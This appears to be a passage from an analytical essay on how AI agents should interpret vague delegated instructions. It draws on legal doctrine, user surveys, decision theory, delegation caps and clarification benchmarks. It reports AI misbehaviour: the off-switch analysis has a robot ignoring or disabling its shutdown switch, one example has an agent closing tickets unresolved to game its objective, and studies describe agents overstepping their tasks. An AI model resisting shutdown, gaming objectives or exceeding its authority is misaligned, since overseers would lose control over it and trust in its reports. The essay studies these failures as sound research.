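OpenAI's rules are more hierarchical than Anthropic's. Root-level rules bind everyone. Users can override user-level principles only explicitly, while context alone can override the weaker defaults called guidelines. In the October revision, OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though an AI model's assessment was that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. The new level still gives some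 protection resembling a clear-statement rule, because an agent may infer much of its task from context but needs explicit words from the user before it stops being careful about side effects. A root-level rule also requires GPT to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

Some products let users add stricter rules. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules for dots, its always-on personal agents, and a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI provides both even though it describes the underlying model as built to understand what the user means, so it evidently doesn't expect that understanding to be enough.

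These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Predicting and auditing judgment

The main objection to contextual reading is that it is hard to predict or check. If the company forbids its agent to sign contracts without written permission, an auditor can search the records for a contract and a permission. But when the agent may sign whenever the context supports it, the auditor has to reconstruct what the agent had read and decide whether it weighed the evidence sensibly. In its own report, the agent will also tend to stress the evidence that supports its decision.

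Context is also easier to forge than permission. Barrett's babysitter can assume that the parent left the tickets on the counter. An AI agent finds its clues in emails, shared folders and web pages, and outsiders can write to some of those. A dishonest seller could send the company a "renewal notice" for a contract that never existed, hoping the agent will take it for an established practice. Such a seller would find it much harder to deceive an agent that accepts permission only from the manager, through one secure channel.

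Developers know about these drawbacks. Anthropic grants that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. The judgment meant to replace rules may also be hard to teach. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, and so don't show a model what to do in hard cases.

A clear-statement rule may be less predictable than it looks. Six of the nine justices accepted the government's reading in either the student loan case or the tariff case and rejected it in the other. Three of them relied on ordinary interpretation, but the other three accepted the major questions doctrine in both cases. In the tariff case, the justices who accepted the doctrine split evenly over whether the President had satisfied it. Someone still has to judge whether an action is large and whether the permission is clear.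 Only cruder rules, such as a ban on any purchase above $1,000, avoid these judgments.

Crude rules fail in situations that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. In the case of the overnight intruder, a strict rule would keep the agent from shutting down the online shop, so the intruder would go on copying customer records. An agent that considered the context would notice that the shutdown is temporary and that the copying can't be undone.

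Anthropic's experience with Claude supports the same conclusion. The company published its first constitution for Claude in 2023 as a set of instructions, and according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Claude struggled to apply them to new situations. Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude AI gets a new constitution embedding safety and ethics* quotes the company's conclusion that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". Anthropic also worries that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. By analogy, an agent trained to ask permission even when the answer is obvious might learn to value avoiding blame over getting the work right. This is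 a developer's account of its own models, and it doesn't show how often good judgment would do better than a well-chosen rule.

Anthropic itself thinks firm rules make sense where errors are severe, where a model's judgment may not be robust, or where not having a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Permanently deleting customer data meets the first condition, and a discount that expires at midnight may well meet the third. Since Anthropic's hard constraints cover neither case, a manager who wants certainty about the backups has to write a rule about them into the instruction.

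## What people mean by an open-ended instruction

Barrett's version of contextual reading depends on most people agreeing with her that "Make sure the kids have fun" doesn't cover a weekend at an amusement park. Someone who favours wide latitude would expect people to read the instruction more broadly. Three law professors have tested her example on ordinary Americans.

### The babysitter survey

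*Major Questions, Common Sense?* (Tobia, Walters and Slocum, 2024) reports a survey of 475 U.S. residents, recruited online and screened for attention. Each participant read about a parent who hires a sitter from Saturday morning to Sunday night, hands over a credit card and tells the sitter to use it "to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." The story then continued in one of five ways, all of which ended with the children having fun. Participants decided whether the sitter had followed or violated the instruction and rated how reasonable the sitter's response was, from 1 (completely unreasonable) to 7 (completely reasonable).

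| What the sitter did | Share who saw a violation | Average reasonableness |
|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film to watch with the children | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played cards with the children and never used the credit card | 49% | 5.83 |
| Took the children to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel | 8% | 4.68 |
| Rented a film that only the sitter watched | 89% | 3.32 |
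| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 3.12 |

(Elsewhere the article gives 85% for the film that only the sitter watched, which doesn't change the pattern.)

Most participants (92%) thought the sitter who took the amusement park trip had followed the instruction, though Barrett expected people to see the trip as going beyond it. But most condemned the sitter who spent the money on a private treat. They seem to have cared more about whom the spending served than about how much was spent, a concern close to the duty of loyalty in private agency law.

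Almost half of those who read about the card games thought that the sitter had violated the instruction by spending nothing. In a summary of the article, Tobia and colleagues suggest that ordinary readers might support something like an "anti-MQD", the reverse of the major questions doctrine, because they judged an agent that underused its authority more harshly than one that used it boldly. The wording probably explains part of this. Barrett's parent handed over the credit card and said only "Make sure the kids have fun", whereas the parent in the survey told the sitter to use the card. A sitter who doesn't use it has disobeyed the literal instruction, and one who spends freely has a better excuse than Barrett's sitter did.

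### Parents, wording and trust

Josh Blackman, a law professor, suspected that parents would answer differently. He wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that he would be incensed by such a trip and would almost certainly fire the babysitter. He also pointed out that the survey hadn't established which respondents had children or had ever hired a babysitter.

Tobia and colleagues replied with a second survey of 445 people, of whom 38% had children and 21% had hired a babysitter. Of all participants, 8% considered the trip a violation, compared with 7% of parents and 10% of those who had hired a sitter. If the five versions went to equal numbers of people, only about 34 parents and 19 people who had hired a sitter read about the trip, but even that few parents are enough to make it unlikely that most parents read the instruction as Blackman does. Other results changed more between the two surveys.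 The share who saw a violation rose from 10% to 21% for the alligator and fell from 49% to 30% for the card games, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

Tobia and colleagues also think that the objection picks the wrong audience. Textualists ask how an ordinary reader understands a rule, and in Barrett's example the reader is the sitter. If the speaker's own view decided the matter, judges in the student loan case would have to ask what Congress thought, which textualists generally refuse to do. This is a good answer to a textualist, but it is less useful for an AI agent, which works for a particular principal and needs to know what that principal meant. An agent working for Blackman should therefore avoid amusement parks, even if the other 92% disagree with him.

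Ilan Wurman, a law professor who defends the major questions doctrine, objected that asking whether the sitter "violated" the instruction invites a literal answer. He predicted that the result "almost certainly would have been different" with other wording. The second survey therefore included two more questions. In response, 85% said the instruction had authorised the trip, but only 57% said an ordinary person would understand it to allow the trip.

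Tobia and colleagues stress that 57% is still a majority, and that the results didn't change as dramatically as Wurman had predicted. But 57% is well below 92%, and it means about four in ten participants thought an ordinary person would not take the instruction to cover the trip. Wurman seems to have been wrong about authorisation and at least partly right about this. Wurman had also suggested asking whether the parent intended the instruction to include such a trip. The second survey left out that question, which comes closest to what an AI agent needs to know.

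Ilya Somin, another law professor, had made an argument like Barrett's and was surprised by the result. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Of Babysitters and Major Questions*, Somin concedes that the result counts against his view, but doubts that the example is a good test. A sitter who has sole charge of the children for a weekend already has sweeping authority, and the parents presumably trust her. Somin also puts a sitter's pay at $20 to $25 an hour and the hotel and tickets at $200 to $300, so the trip would probably cost less than the sitter. He would like surveys that cover many kinds of vague delegation, including some where the two sides have no existing relationship of trust.

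If Somin is right, the participants were paying attention to context and found more permission in it than Barrett did. The survey would then count against her reading of the example but not against contextual reading as a method. It would also be weaker evidence about the cloud account. The three-year commitment, at $504,000, is not a modest addition. Administrator access also doesn't show the kind of trust that parents place in a weekend sitter, because the company may have granted it only so that the agent could shut down machines.

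### Do high stakes make words less clear?

Wurman's own defence of the doctrine starts from the philosophical idea that people know less when more depends on being right. If so, a statute might be clear enough to authorise a small action but not a large one. An AI agent could likewise treat "get our cloud bill down" as clear about temporary files but ambiguous about contracts, simply because contracts cost more.

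Tobia and colleagues tested this on 469 people with an example that philosophers often use. Bob and his wife want to deposit some money on a Friday, but the lines at the bank are long. Bob suggests coming back on Saturday, and says he knows the bank will be open because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version little depends on the deposit, while in the other an important cheque will bounce unless the money is in the account by Monday. In the low-stakes version 95% of participants accepted Bob's statement that he knew, compared with 86% in the high-stakes version. On a stricter question, which offered the alternative that Bob only thinks he knows, the figures were 78% and 66%.

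Bob's wife then looks up the bank's hours on its website. Participants saw one of four notices, which ranged from "The bank is open on Saturdays" to "The bank is open during regular business hours", and judged whether it was clear about Saturday. The stakes made no detectable difference for any of the notices. Wurman reported a colleague's objection that Bob was the one with something to lose, so participants should have judged whether the notice was clear to him. In the second survey they did, and the stakes again made no detectable difference. With the vaguest notice, 61% called it unclear when the stakes were high and 59% when they were low.

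A notice about opening hours doesn't give anyone power to act, so the experiment differs from cases involving a statute or a manager's message. It still suggests that people distinguish between how clear the words are and how expensive an action would be, which an agent could easily confuse. The expense is a good reason to want more evidence before acting, as in the calculation where the agent had to be at least 70% sure before signing, but it isn't a reason to report that the manager's words are unclear. An agent that wants to ask about the commitment can say that a mistake would be expensive.

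### Following an instruction and responding well to it

The babysitter survey's most useful result for AI agents is that people evidently judge whether the sitter followed the instruction separately from whether the sitter acted sensibly. Participants rated hiring the alligator as the least reasonable choice, slightly below the sitter's private film, yet 90% of them thought it followed the instruction. They rated the trip to the amusement park more than two points less reasonable than pizza and a film, but were almost as likely to think it followed the instruction.

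Tobia and colleagues also asked whether the sitter had complied with the instruction's literal meaning and whether the sitter had served its purpose. Judgments about violation tracked literal meaning more closely than purpose (correlations of 0.67 and 0.49). Judgments about reasonableness seemed to track purpose more closely. They call this part of the analysis exploratory, but it helps explain the alligator case, in which the sitter followed the literal words but chose an unreasonable way to look after small children.

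A court reviewing a government agency may care only about compliance, but a principal wants more than that. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to bring a bill down before Friday, and the agent does so by deleting the customer backups. Many people would probably agree that the agent had followed the instruction, but the manager would still be furious, with good reason. A developer who scored agents only on whether they had followed their instructions would give this one a nearly perfect score.

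This weakens the case for letting an agent adopt any reading it could defend afterwards. The survey supports the claim that people read delegations broadly, but a broad permission only sets the outer limit of what the agent may do. The agent still has to choose well within that limit, which is roughly what Saiger asked of government agencies under *Chevron*. Someone who wants agents to ask first, or to wait for clear permission, therefore only has to show that acting without doing so could easily be a poor response, not that it would be disobedient.

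The survey has two relevant limits. Every version ended happily, so participants never judged a trip on which a child got hurt, or one that the parent discovered from a credit card statement. But an agent has to choose before it knows how things will turn out. Participants also judged a stranger's babysitter, and were not asked what they would want from someone working for them, or from software.

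### What users want from AI agents

People may well give software less room than they give a sitter. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, each of whom considered nine of 45 tasks. On average, they trusted an AI agent less than a human worker with the same task (3.02 against 3.41 on a five-point scale). They wanted to hand over the whole task in 15% of responses, none of it in 16%, and part of it in the rest. Travel and communication were the most popular tasks to automate, and emotional support was the least.

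When participants described in their own words how an AI system should do a task, many gave it a large share of the work and kept some role for themselves. Wheeler and colleagues read this as a preference for bounded autonomy, in which people often keep the final say. Only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override, so the evidence for that last claim is weaker than it may seem. But people may expect to approve the work without saying so, just as a manager may expect to keep backups without mentioning them.

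An experiment with a real agent shows how this can happen. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. One of the five tasks was to draft and send an email to a professor, and the agent sent it without showing the students the draft first. All 20 students objected in their comments. They also rated how much they wanted the agent to check with them before acting. Their ratings averaged 4.65 out of 5 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks.

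Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", regret that the agent acted without approval even though it did the job adequately. The students gave the email 3.70 out of 5 for success, the lowest score of the five tasks, so some of them may also have disliked its content. People who permit a kind of action may still not approve of the particular action the agent takes. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a review. A clear-statement rule would not have helped this student, because the instruction to send was explicit.

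High stakes alone didn't have this effect. The students were fairly relaxed when the agent checked which version of a graded assignment to submit, which the researchers considered the most consequential task. The agent only gave advice in that task, and the student could verify it before acting. The email reached someone else, and nobody could take it back. The researchers can't say which of those two facts mattered more, and the study covered only 20 students at one university, but the result fits the view that a rule for AI agents should give great weight to irreversibility.

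Users also object to small extras. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 34 participants approved or refused each action individually. Thirty of them let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it add $12 of travel insurance, 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and seven let it announce the trip in public. A rule that restrains only large actions would miss some of what these people wanted to stop, such as the insurance. However, refusing had no consequences for them in a simulation, and they might have refused less often with real errands.

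Their answers weren't very stable either. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants what they would let an assistant do on its own. In 56 cases, the agent later asked participants in one group for permission to do something they had said it should never do, and they approved 24 of those requests. They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details. But Anthropic asks Claude to avoid high-stakes actions that its principals "would prohibit if asked", and what they would prohibit is hard to predict if the answer depends on when someone asks.

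Professional users seem to consider both context and some fixed limits when deciding what an agent may do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About two-thirds of survey respondents said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task, and slightly more were less likely to approve deleting files. Four in five were more willing to approve an action in an isolated environment, where a mistake could do less damage. Yet 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. The agent in the cloud account already has such rights, which many of these practitioners would have objected to granting.

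Users also complain more often about agents overstepping than about agents asking needless questions. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 reports of agents departing from users' expectations, mostly from Reddit communities about coding. Agents went beyond the task in 7.5% of the reports, took consequential steps without asking in 4.2%, and asked unnecessarily in only 1.2%. People post about what annoys them, and the researchers warn that these shares don't measure how often each failure happens. They therefore asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of the failures. These users rated needless questions among the least serious, at 1.93 out of 5. They considered consequential actions taken without permission more serious and harder to notice.

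## When a question is worth its cost

Experienced users rated needless questions among an agent's least serious failures, but still as failures. Each question takes some of the principal's time, while acting without asking risks doing something the principal didn't want. A short calculation compares the two, and most of the dispute over asking is about which numbers to use in it.

### Asking, acting or leaving it alone

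Suppose an agent is considering one action and thinks the principal wants it with probability p. The action gains G if the principal wants it and loses L if not. A question costs c, which covers the time the principal takes to read it, find the answer and get back to work. If the principal answers at once and correctly, the agent's three options have these expected values:

- Act without asking: pG − (1 − p)L
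- Ask, and act only if the answer is yes: pG − c
- Leave it alone: 0

Asking is better than acting when (1 − p)L > c, so the agent should act without asking only if its confidence p is above 1 − c/L. The agent collects the gain G whether or not it asks, so even a large possible saving doesn't justify skipping the question.

If a question costs the manager of the cloud account $50, the results are:

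| Action | Loss if unwanted | Confidence needed to act without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | $20 | Never worth asking |
| Shut down idle machines | $1,000 | 95% |
| Delete customer backups | $500,000 | 99.99% |

Asking about the temporary files would cause more trouble than the worst mistake the agent could make with them. When the agent weighs the harm a mistake could do, it should include harm to other people, such as the customers whose data is in the backups, or it will ask too rarely.

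This is a sliding scale, closer to Lord Camden's idea that clarity should grow with the power claimed than to a doctrine with two levels. An action that could lose $10,000 needs 99.5% confidence, and the requirement rises with the possible loss, without any threshold. Near the top, though, the scale works much like a clear-statement rule. Confidence of 99.99% is justified only if the agent would be wrong at most once in 10,000 similar cases, and a one-line message can hardly support that. If the agent believes it is 99.99% sure but is right only 99% of the time, not asking saves $50 but carries an expected loss of $5,000. This is a realistic worry, since Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that agents tend to be overconfident.

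The gain does matter when the agent decides whether to raise an action at all. Asking is better than doing nothing only when pG > c, so the agent doesn't have to consult the manager about every far-fetched way to save money. If shutting down a machine would save $400, the agent should leave it running if its confidence is below 12.5%, ask if it is between 12.5% and 95%, and shut the machine down if it is above 95%.

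Delay can change whether the agent should ask before acting. The faulty program that starts new machines overnight costs $2,000 an hour, so waiting eight hours for the manager would cost $16,000. If stopping a program somebody needed would cost $5,000, the agent should stop this one without waiting when there is more than about a 24% chance that the manager would want that. The agent needed 70% confidence to sign the three-year commitment when the manager was on a flight and the discount was about to expire, because waiting meant losing the saving. It needs 99.99% confidence when the manager is at a desk.

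### Stakes as well as doubt

Under a simpler rule, the agent would ask whenever its confidence fell below a fixed level. If that level were 95%, the agent would ask about the temporary files when it was 90% sure, but delete the backups without asking when it was 96% sure. Skipping the question about the backups would save $50 at an expected loss of $20,000.

Some methods for training or prompting agents don't account for what is at stake when deciding whether to ask a question. Matsnev has the agent report its doubt about what the user wants separately from its doubt about how to do it, which is useful because only the first calls for a question to the user. But the agent asks whenever its doubt about what the user wants passes a fixed threshold, regardless of the stakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model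 for questions whose answers make the user's true goal look more probable. This discourages vague questions, but the reward doesn't depend on whether a misunderstanding would cost $20 or $500,000.

Decision theorists would measure a question by how much the answer improves the decision that follows, which they call its value of information. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a minimum test, under which a question has no such value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its authority, or the value of its later actions. Asking the manager which team created the temporary files fails this test because the agent would delete them whatever the reply.

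*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want and assigns a probability to each possibility. It then predicts the likely answers to each question it could ask, estimates how much better its best action would be after each answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the best question only if the result is positive. The researchers tested the procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, with penalties of several sizes. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers set the payoffs in advance. For example, they made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess about an animal. An agent in a cloud account must work out for itself how much harm a mistake would do.

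A principal can also correct an agent after it acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in a similar procedure. When simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, the procedure often calculated no benefit from asking first. Similarly, if anyone can restart an idle machine within minutes, the loss from a wrong shutdown might be $30 instead of $1,000, and the agent shouldn't ask. This reasoning doesn't apply to the backups, because a mistake with them can't be corrected afterward.

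### Questions the principal doesn't read

So far the principal has read every question carefully. Suppose instead that the manager always approves a wanted action but catches an unwanted one only with probability q, and otherwise clicks yes. Asking is then worth pG − (1 − p)(1 − q)L − c, and it beats acting only when

(1 − p)qL > c.

The confidence an agent needs to act on the idle machines without asking falls from 95% to 90% if the manager catches half of all mistakes, and to 50% if the manager catches one in ten. If the manager catches one in twenty or fewer, asking about the machines isn't worthwhile.

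This does not give the agent permission to go ahead with large actions. Suppose that deleting the backups would save $2,000, that the agent is 90% sure the manager wants it, and that the manager catches half of all mistakes. Acting has an expected loss of $48,200. Asking is better but still has an expected loss of $23,250, because the manager may approve the deletion without reading the question. The agent does best to leave the backups alone. Asking becomes worthwhile only if the manager would catch more than 96.5% of mistakes, so the question would have to be very hard to misread.

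The manager's attention to each question probably also depends on how many the agent asks. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the manager wants an action that would lose $500,000 if unwanted, and it asks to confirm. The manager would catch a mistake 95% of the time if this question came alone, but only 85% of the time if it came with ten trivial ones. The trivial questions therefore add $5,000 to the expected loss and take $500 of the manager's time. That makes the cost of each one $550, and an agent that counts only the $50 of time will ask too many.

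If a question costs $550, the agent should never ask whether to shut down an idle machine to save $400. It should shut the machine down if it is more than about 71% sure, and otherwise leave it running. These figures are invented, and it would take an experiment to find out how quickly real managers stop reading. But if their attention falls at all as questions add up, each extra question makes the others worth less, and the most important one loses the most value.

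### The off-switch game

A well-known model of AI safety covers the case where asking takes no time or effort. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is meant to do whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once without consulting the human. It can say what it plans to do and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero to the human.

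In this model, a rational human allows the action exactly when it is good for them, so the robot can expect the better outcome if it waits for the human's decision. If U is the action's value to the human, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the robot could get by acting or switching itself off. If there are only two possible outcomes, the advantage of waiting over the next-best option is the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L. For the three-year commitment at 60% confidence, that advantage is $129,600.

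As long as the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, it strictly prefers to wait, however confident it is. This is the formal argument behind Kolt's suggestion that developers train agents to be humble. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful to the human, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

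The result depends heavily on the human being rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They therefore also model a human who makes mistakes, though less often when more is at stake. The robot should then wait if it is uncertain and the human is fairly reliable, but by its own calculation it does better to ignore an erratic human when it is confident.

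This human, unlike the manager who clicks yes to everything, sometimes stops good actions as well as bad ones, so waiting can do harm even when c is zero. If a manager wrongly refuses a wanted action with probability r, asking is better than acting only when (1 − p)qL > c + prG. The model of human error is also somewhat optimistic in the case of the backups, because a manager who approves a message without reading it doesn't know how much is at stake and so won't be more careful when the stakes are high.

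Critics have questioned several other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot would do given any beliefs and any pattern of errors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a human who doesn't see everything relevant. A manager who approves a vaguely described "storage clean-up" is in this position.

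*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* cites two earlier objections that concern the robot's own doubt. The first, the "problem of fully updated deference", is that the robot has no further reason to wait for the human's reactions once it has learned everything they can teach it. The second, in Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), is that a programming error in how the robot represents human preferences can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves acknowledge a related limit. If the robot could learn about the human's preferences in some other way, it might disable the switch first, gather the information and then decide alone.

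### When a fixed limit beats the agent's estimate

In all these calculations, the agent estimates p, its own chance of being right. If it leans towards acting, it will overestimate p and skip questions it should have asked. The principal can avoid relying on that estimate by capping something visible, such as an amount of money, and letting the agent choose freely below the cap.

An AI agent can lean this way without wanting anything for itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve support tickets quickly and closes them unresolved, because that satisfies the written objective. An agent may also rely on information the principal would have rejected, such as a claim on a vendor's web page.

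The economist Bengt Holmström began analysing the choice of a cap in the late 1970s, in work that includes *On The Theory of Delegation*. In this model, the principal can't reward or fine the agent, only decide which actions to allow. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) sets out the standard version. The principal's ideal action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent knows where it is. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the ideal. The agent always prefers an action that is a fixed amount b above the ideal.

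In the cloud account, the action might be how much to spend on reserved machines, with the right amount anywhere between $0 and $100,000. An agent that leans upward by $30,000 has b = 0.3. If the principal sets a cap k, the agent takes its favourite action until it reaches the cap, and then stays there. For a cap between b and 1, the expected loss is

b²(k − b) + [b³ + (1 − k)³]/3.

The first term covers the cases where the agent can do what it prefers and misses the ideal by exactly b, and the second covers the cases where the cap prevents this. As the cap k rises, the loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − k)², which is zero at k = 1 − b, so the best cap for this agent is 0.7, or $70,000.

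Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give a more intuitive reason. The best cap is the action the principal would choose knowing only that the agent had reached the cap. This agent reaches the cap of 0.7 whenever the ideal is above 0.4, and the average ideal between 0.4 and 1 is 0.7.

With this cap, the agent can choose what it prefers in 40% of cases, with a loss of 0.09 each time. In the other 60%, it stays at the cap, and the average loss is 0.03. The overall loss is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.054. The table compares this with the loss when the agent has full freedom and when it has none and must always choose 0.5.

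| Agent's lean (b) | Full freedom | Best cap | No freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When the lean is small, a cap hardly matters, and the principal would lose far more by giving the agent no freedom than by leaving out the cap. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) observes that an agent needs enough discretion to use its better knowledge. At a lean of 0.3, full freedom is slightly worse than none, but the cap is much better than either. At 0.5, the agent's knowledge no longer helps the principal, and the best rule is a single fixed action.

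The figure of 0.090 for full freedom assumes that the agent can go above 1. If it could spend at most $100,000, the loss would be 0.072, and the cap would still be better. Other assumptions matter more. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that a simple range of allowed actions is the best rule when the principal's and agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned, but it isn't always best. Anesi and Seidmann find that when there are only a few possible ideal actions, the principal may also need to rule out some actions in the middle. The standard model also assumes that the agent already knows the ideal action. Ball and Gao consider an agent that must work to find out, and show that tight limits can weaken its reason to investigate, just as an agent that may never shut down a machine has little reason to check the job schedules.

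The principal must also know how far the agent leans, which is hard with an AI system. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, solve the case where the principal has only a probability distribution for the lean. As long as no possible lean is too large, the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average of b². If the lean is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the cap falls to about 0.64, even though the average lean is still 0.3. So uncertainty about an agent's lean is a reason to tighten the cap. They also show that, under the same conditions, the principal can't do better by asking the agent how biased it is and offering a choice of caps, because any agent can give the answer that suits it. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, also finds that a single cap for all agents can be best when large errors do enough harm.

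*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) explains that even a correctly set cap can be so restrictive that both sides would sometimes prefer a higher action. If the right amount for the reserved machines is $90,000, the manager and the agent both want to spend more than the $70,000 cap allows. The manager still shouldn't raise the cap, because the agent would also spend the extra money when the right amount was $50,000. Kleiner shows that combining decisions can recover some of the lost freedom. If the agent leans toward overspending by the same large amount on two independent purchases, the manager can fix the total and let the agent divide it, because the lean gives the agent no reason to favour one purchase over the other.

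Holmström's model leaves out the simplest remedy, which is to let the agent ask when it wants to exceed the cap. Suppose the manager answers by choosing the right amount. Even the agent with a lean of 0.3 would then ask only when the right amount is above $70,000, which happens in 30% of cases. When the right amount is lower, the manager would only bring the figure down, so the agent would rather stay at $70,000 than ask. The expected loss falls from 0.054 to 0.045, before counting the burden of the questions.

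## How well AI agents notice ambiguity and ask

The formula for when to ask uses the agent's estimate of how likely it is to be right. An agent that doesn't notice the second meaning of "our cloud bill" won't doubt its reading, so it won't ask.

In 2026 several groups of researchers tested how often agents notice ambiguous instructions and ask about them. Most of the groups removed part of a complete instruction and watched what agents did. The agents generally guessed more often than they asked needlessly, but the rates varied widely across models and kinds of work.

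### Long tasks with details missing

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that agents could make good progress on when the instructions were complete. They come from three existing benchmarks, which cover using software tools, office work in a simulated company, and repairs to real software. A language model split each instruction into pieces of information, such as the goal, a limit or the source of the data, and deleted one or two. The researchers then ran agents on the shortened instructions to see whether the omission mattered. On some tasks every attempt failed, on others the results varied, and on the rest agents reliably worked out what was missing. The final test has 285 shortened instructions, with some from each of these three groups. Agents could question a simulated user, who knew the deleted details and told them to use their own judgment about anything else.

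The table gives the share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question.

| Model | Software tools | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 asked on nearly every tool task, although agents could do a fifth of those tasks reliably without the missing details. Sonnet 4.5 asked in most of its office attempts but seldom when repairing code, where an agent may need fewer questions because it can look up clues in the code. Even so, Sonnet solved 96% of the original repair tasks in at least one of three attempts but only 79% of the shortened ones, and being able to ask didn't raise the 79%. GPT-5.2 went from 69% to 91% on the shortened tasks when it could ask.

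Pu and colleagues also had a language model judge the attempts in which an agent asked something. The judge found that GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38% of these attempts and failed to ask needed ones in 21%. The other four models more often failed to ask needed questions than asked needless ones. The difference was clearest for Gemini 3 Flash, which failed to ask needed questions in 31% of attempts and asked needless ones in 8%. These figures exclude attempts in which the agent asked nothing, so they probably understate how often agents guessed. All five models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

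What an agent is told about its user also changes how often it asks. In 300 attempts at the tool tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions by default, and its progress score was 23.3 points higher than when it couldn't ask. When the prompt described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. When the prompt said the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. Going from the busy user to the default added 62 questions and 6.6 points, while going from the default to the waiting user added 80 questions but only 2.3 points. A manager who writes "only interrupt me if you have to" will probably get fewer questions and a somewhat worse result.

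In a smaller comparison with Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers replaced some details with vague words such as "the file" instead of deleting them. The vague wording could be harder for agents than a deletion because it often led them to make wrong assumptions confidently. Agents may notice a missing detail (a gap, in the terms used for statutes) more easily than a vague one (an ambiguity).

### Clear and unclear versions of one task

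An agent that always asks would score well on a test made up only of unclear instructions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pairing clear tasks with unclear ones. In the cloud account, a pair might be "Delete the backups made before 2020" and "Delete the old backups". An agent passes only if it carries out the clear instruction and either asks about the unclear one or declines to act on it. An agent that always acts or always asks therefore scores zero.

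The test has 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs (59.5%), followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%), though both companies now have newer models. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the clear versions correctly and 59.1% of the unclear ones. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, with 91.7% on the clear versions and 43.6% on the unclear ones. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the unclear versions (79.0%) than on the clear ones (76.5%).

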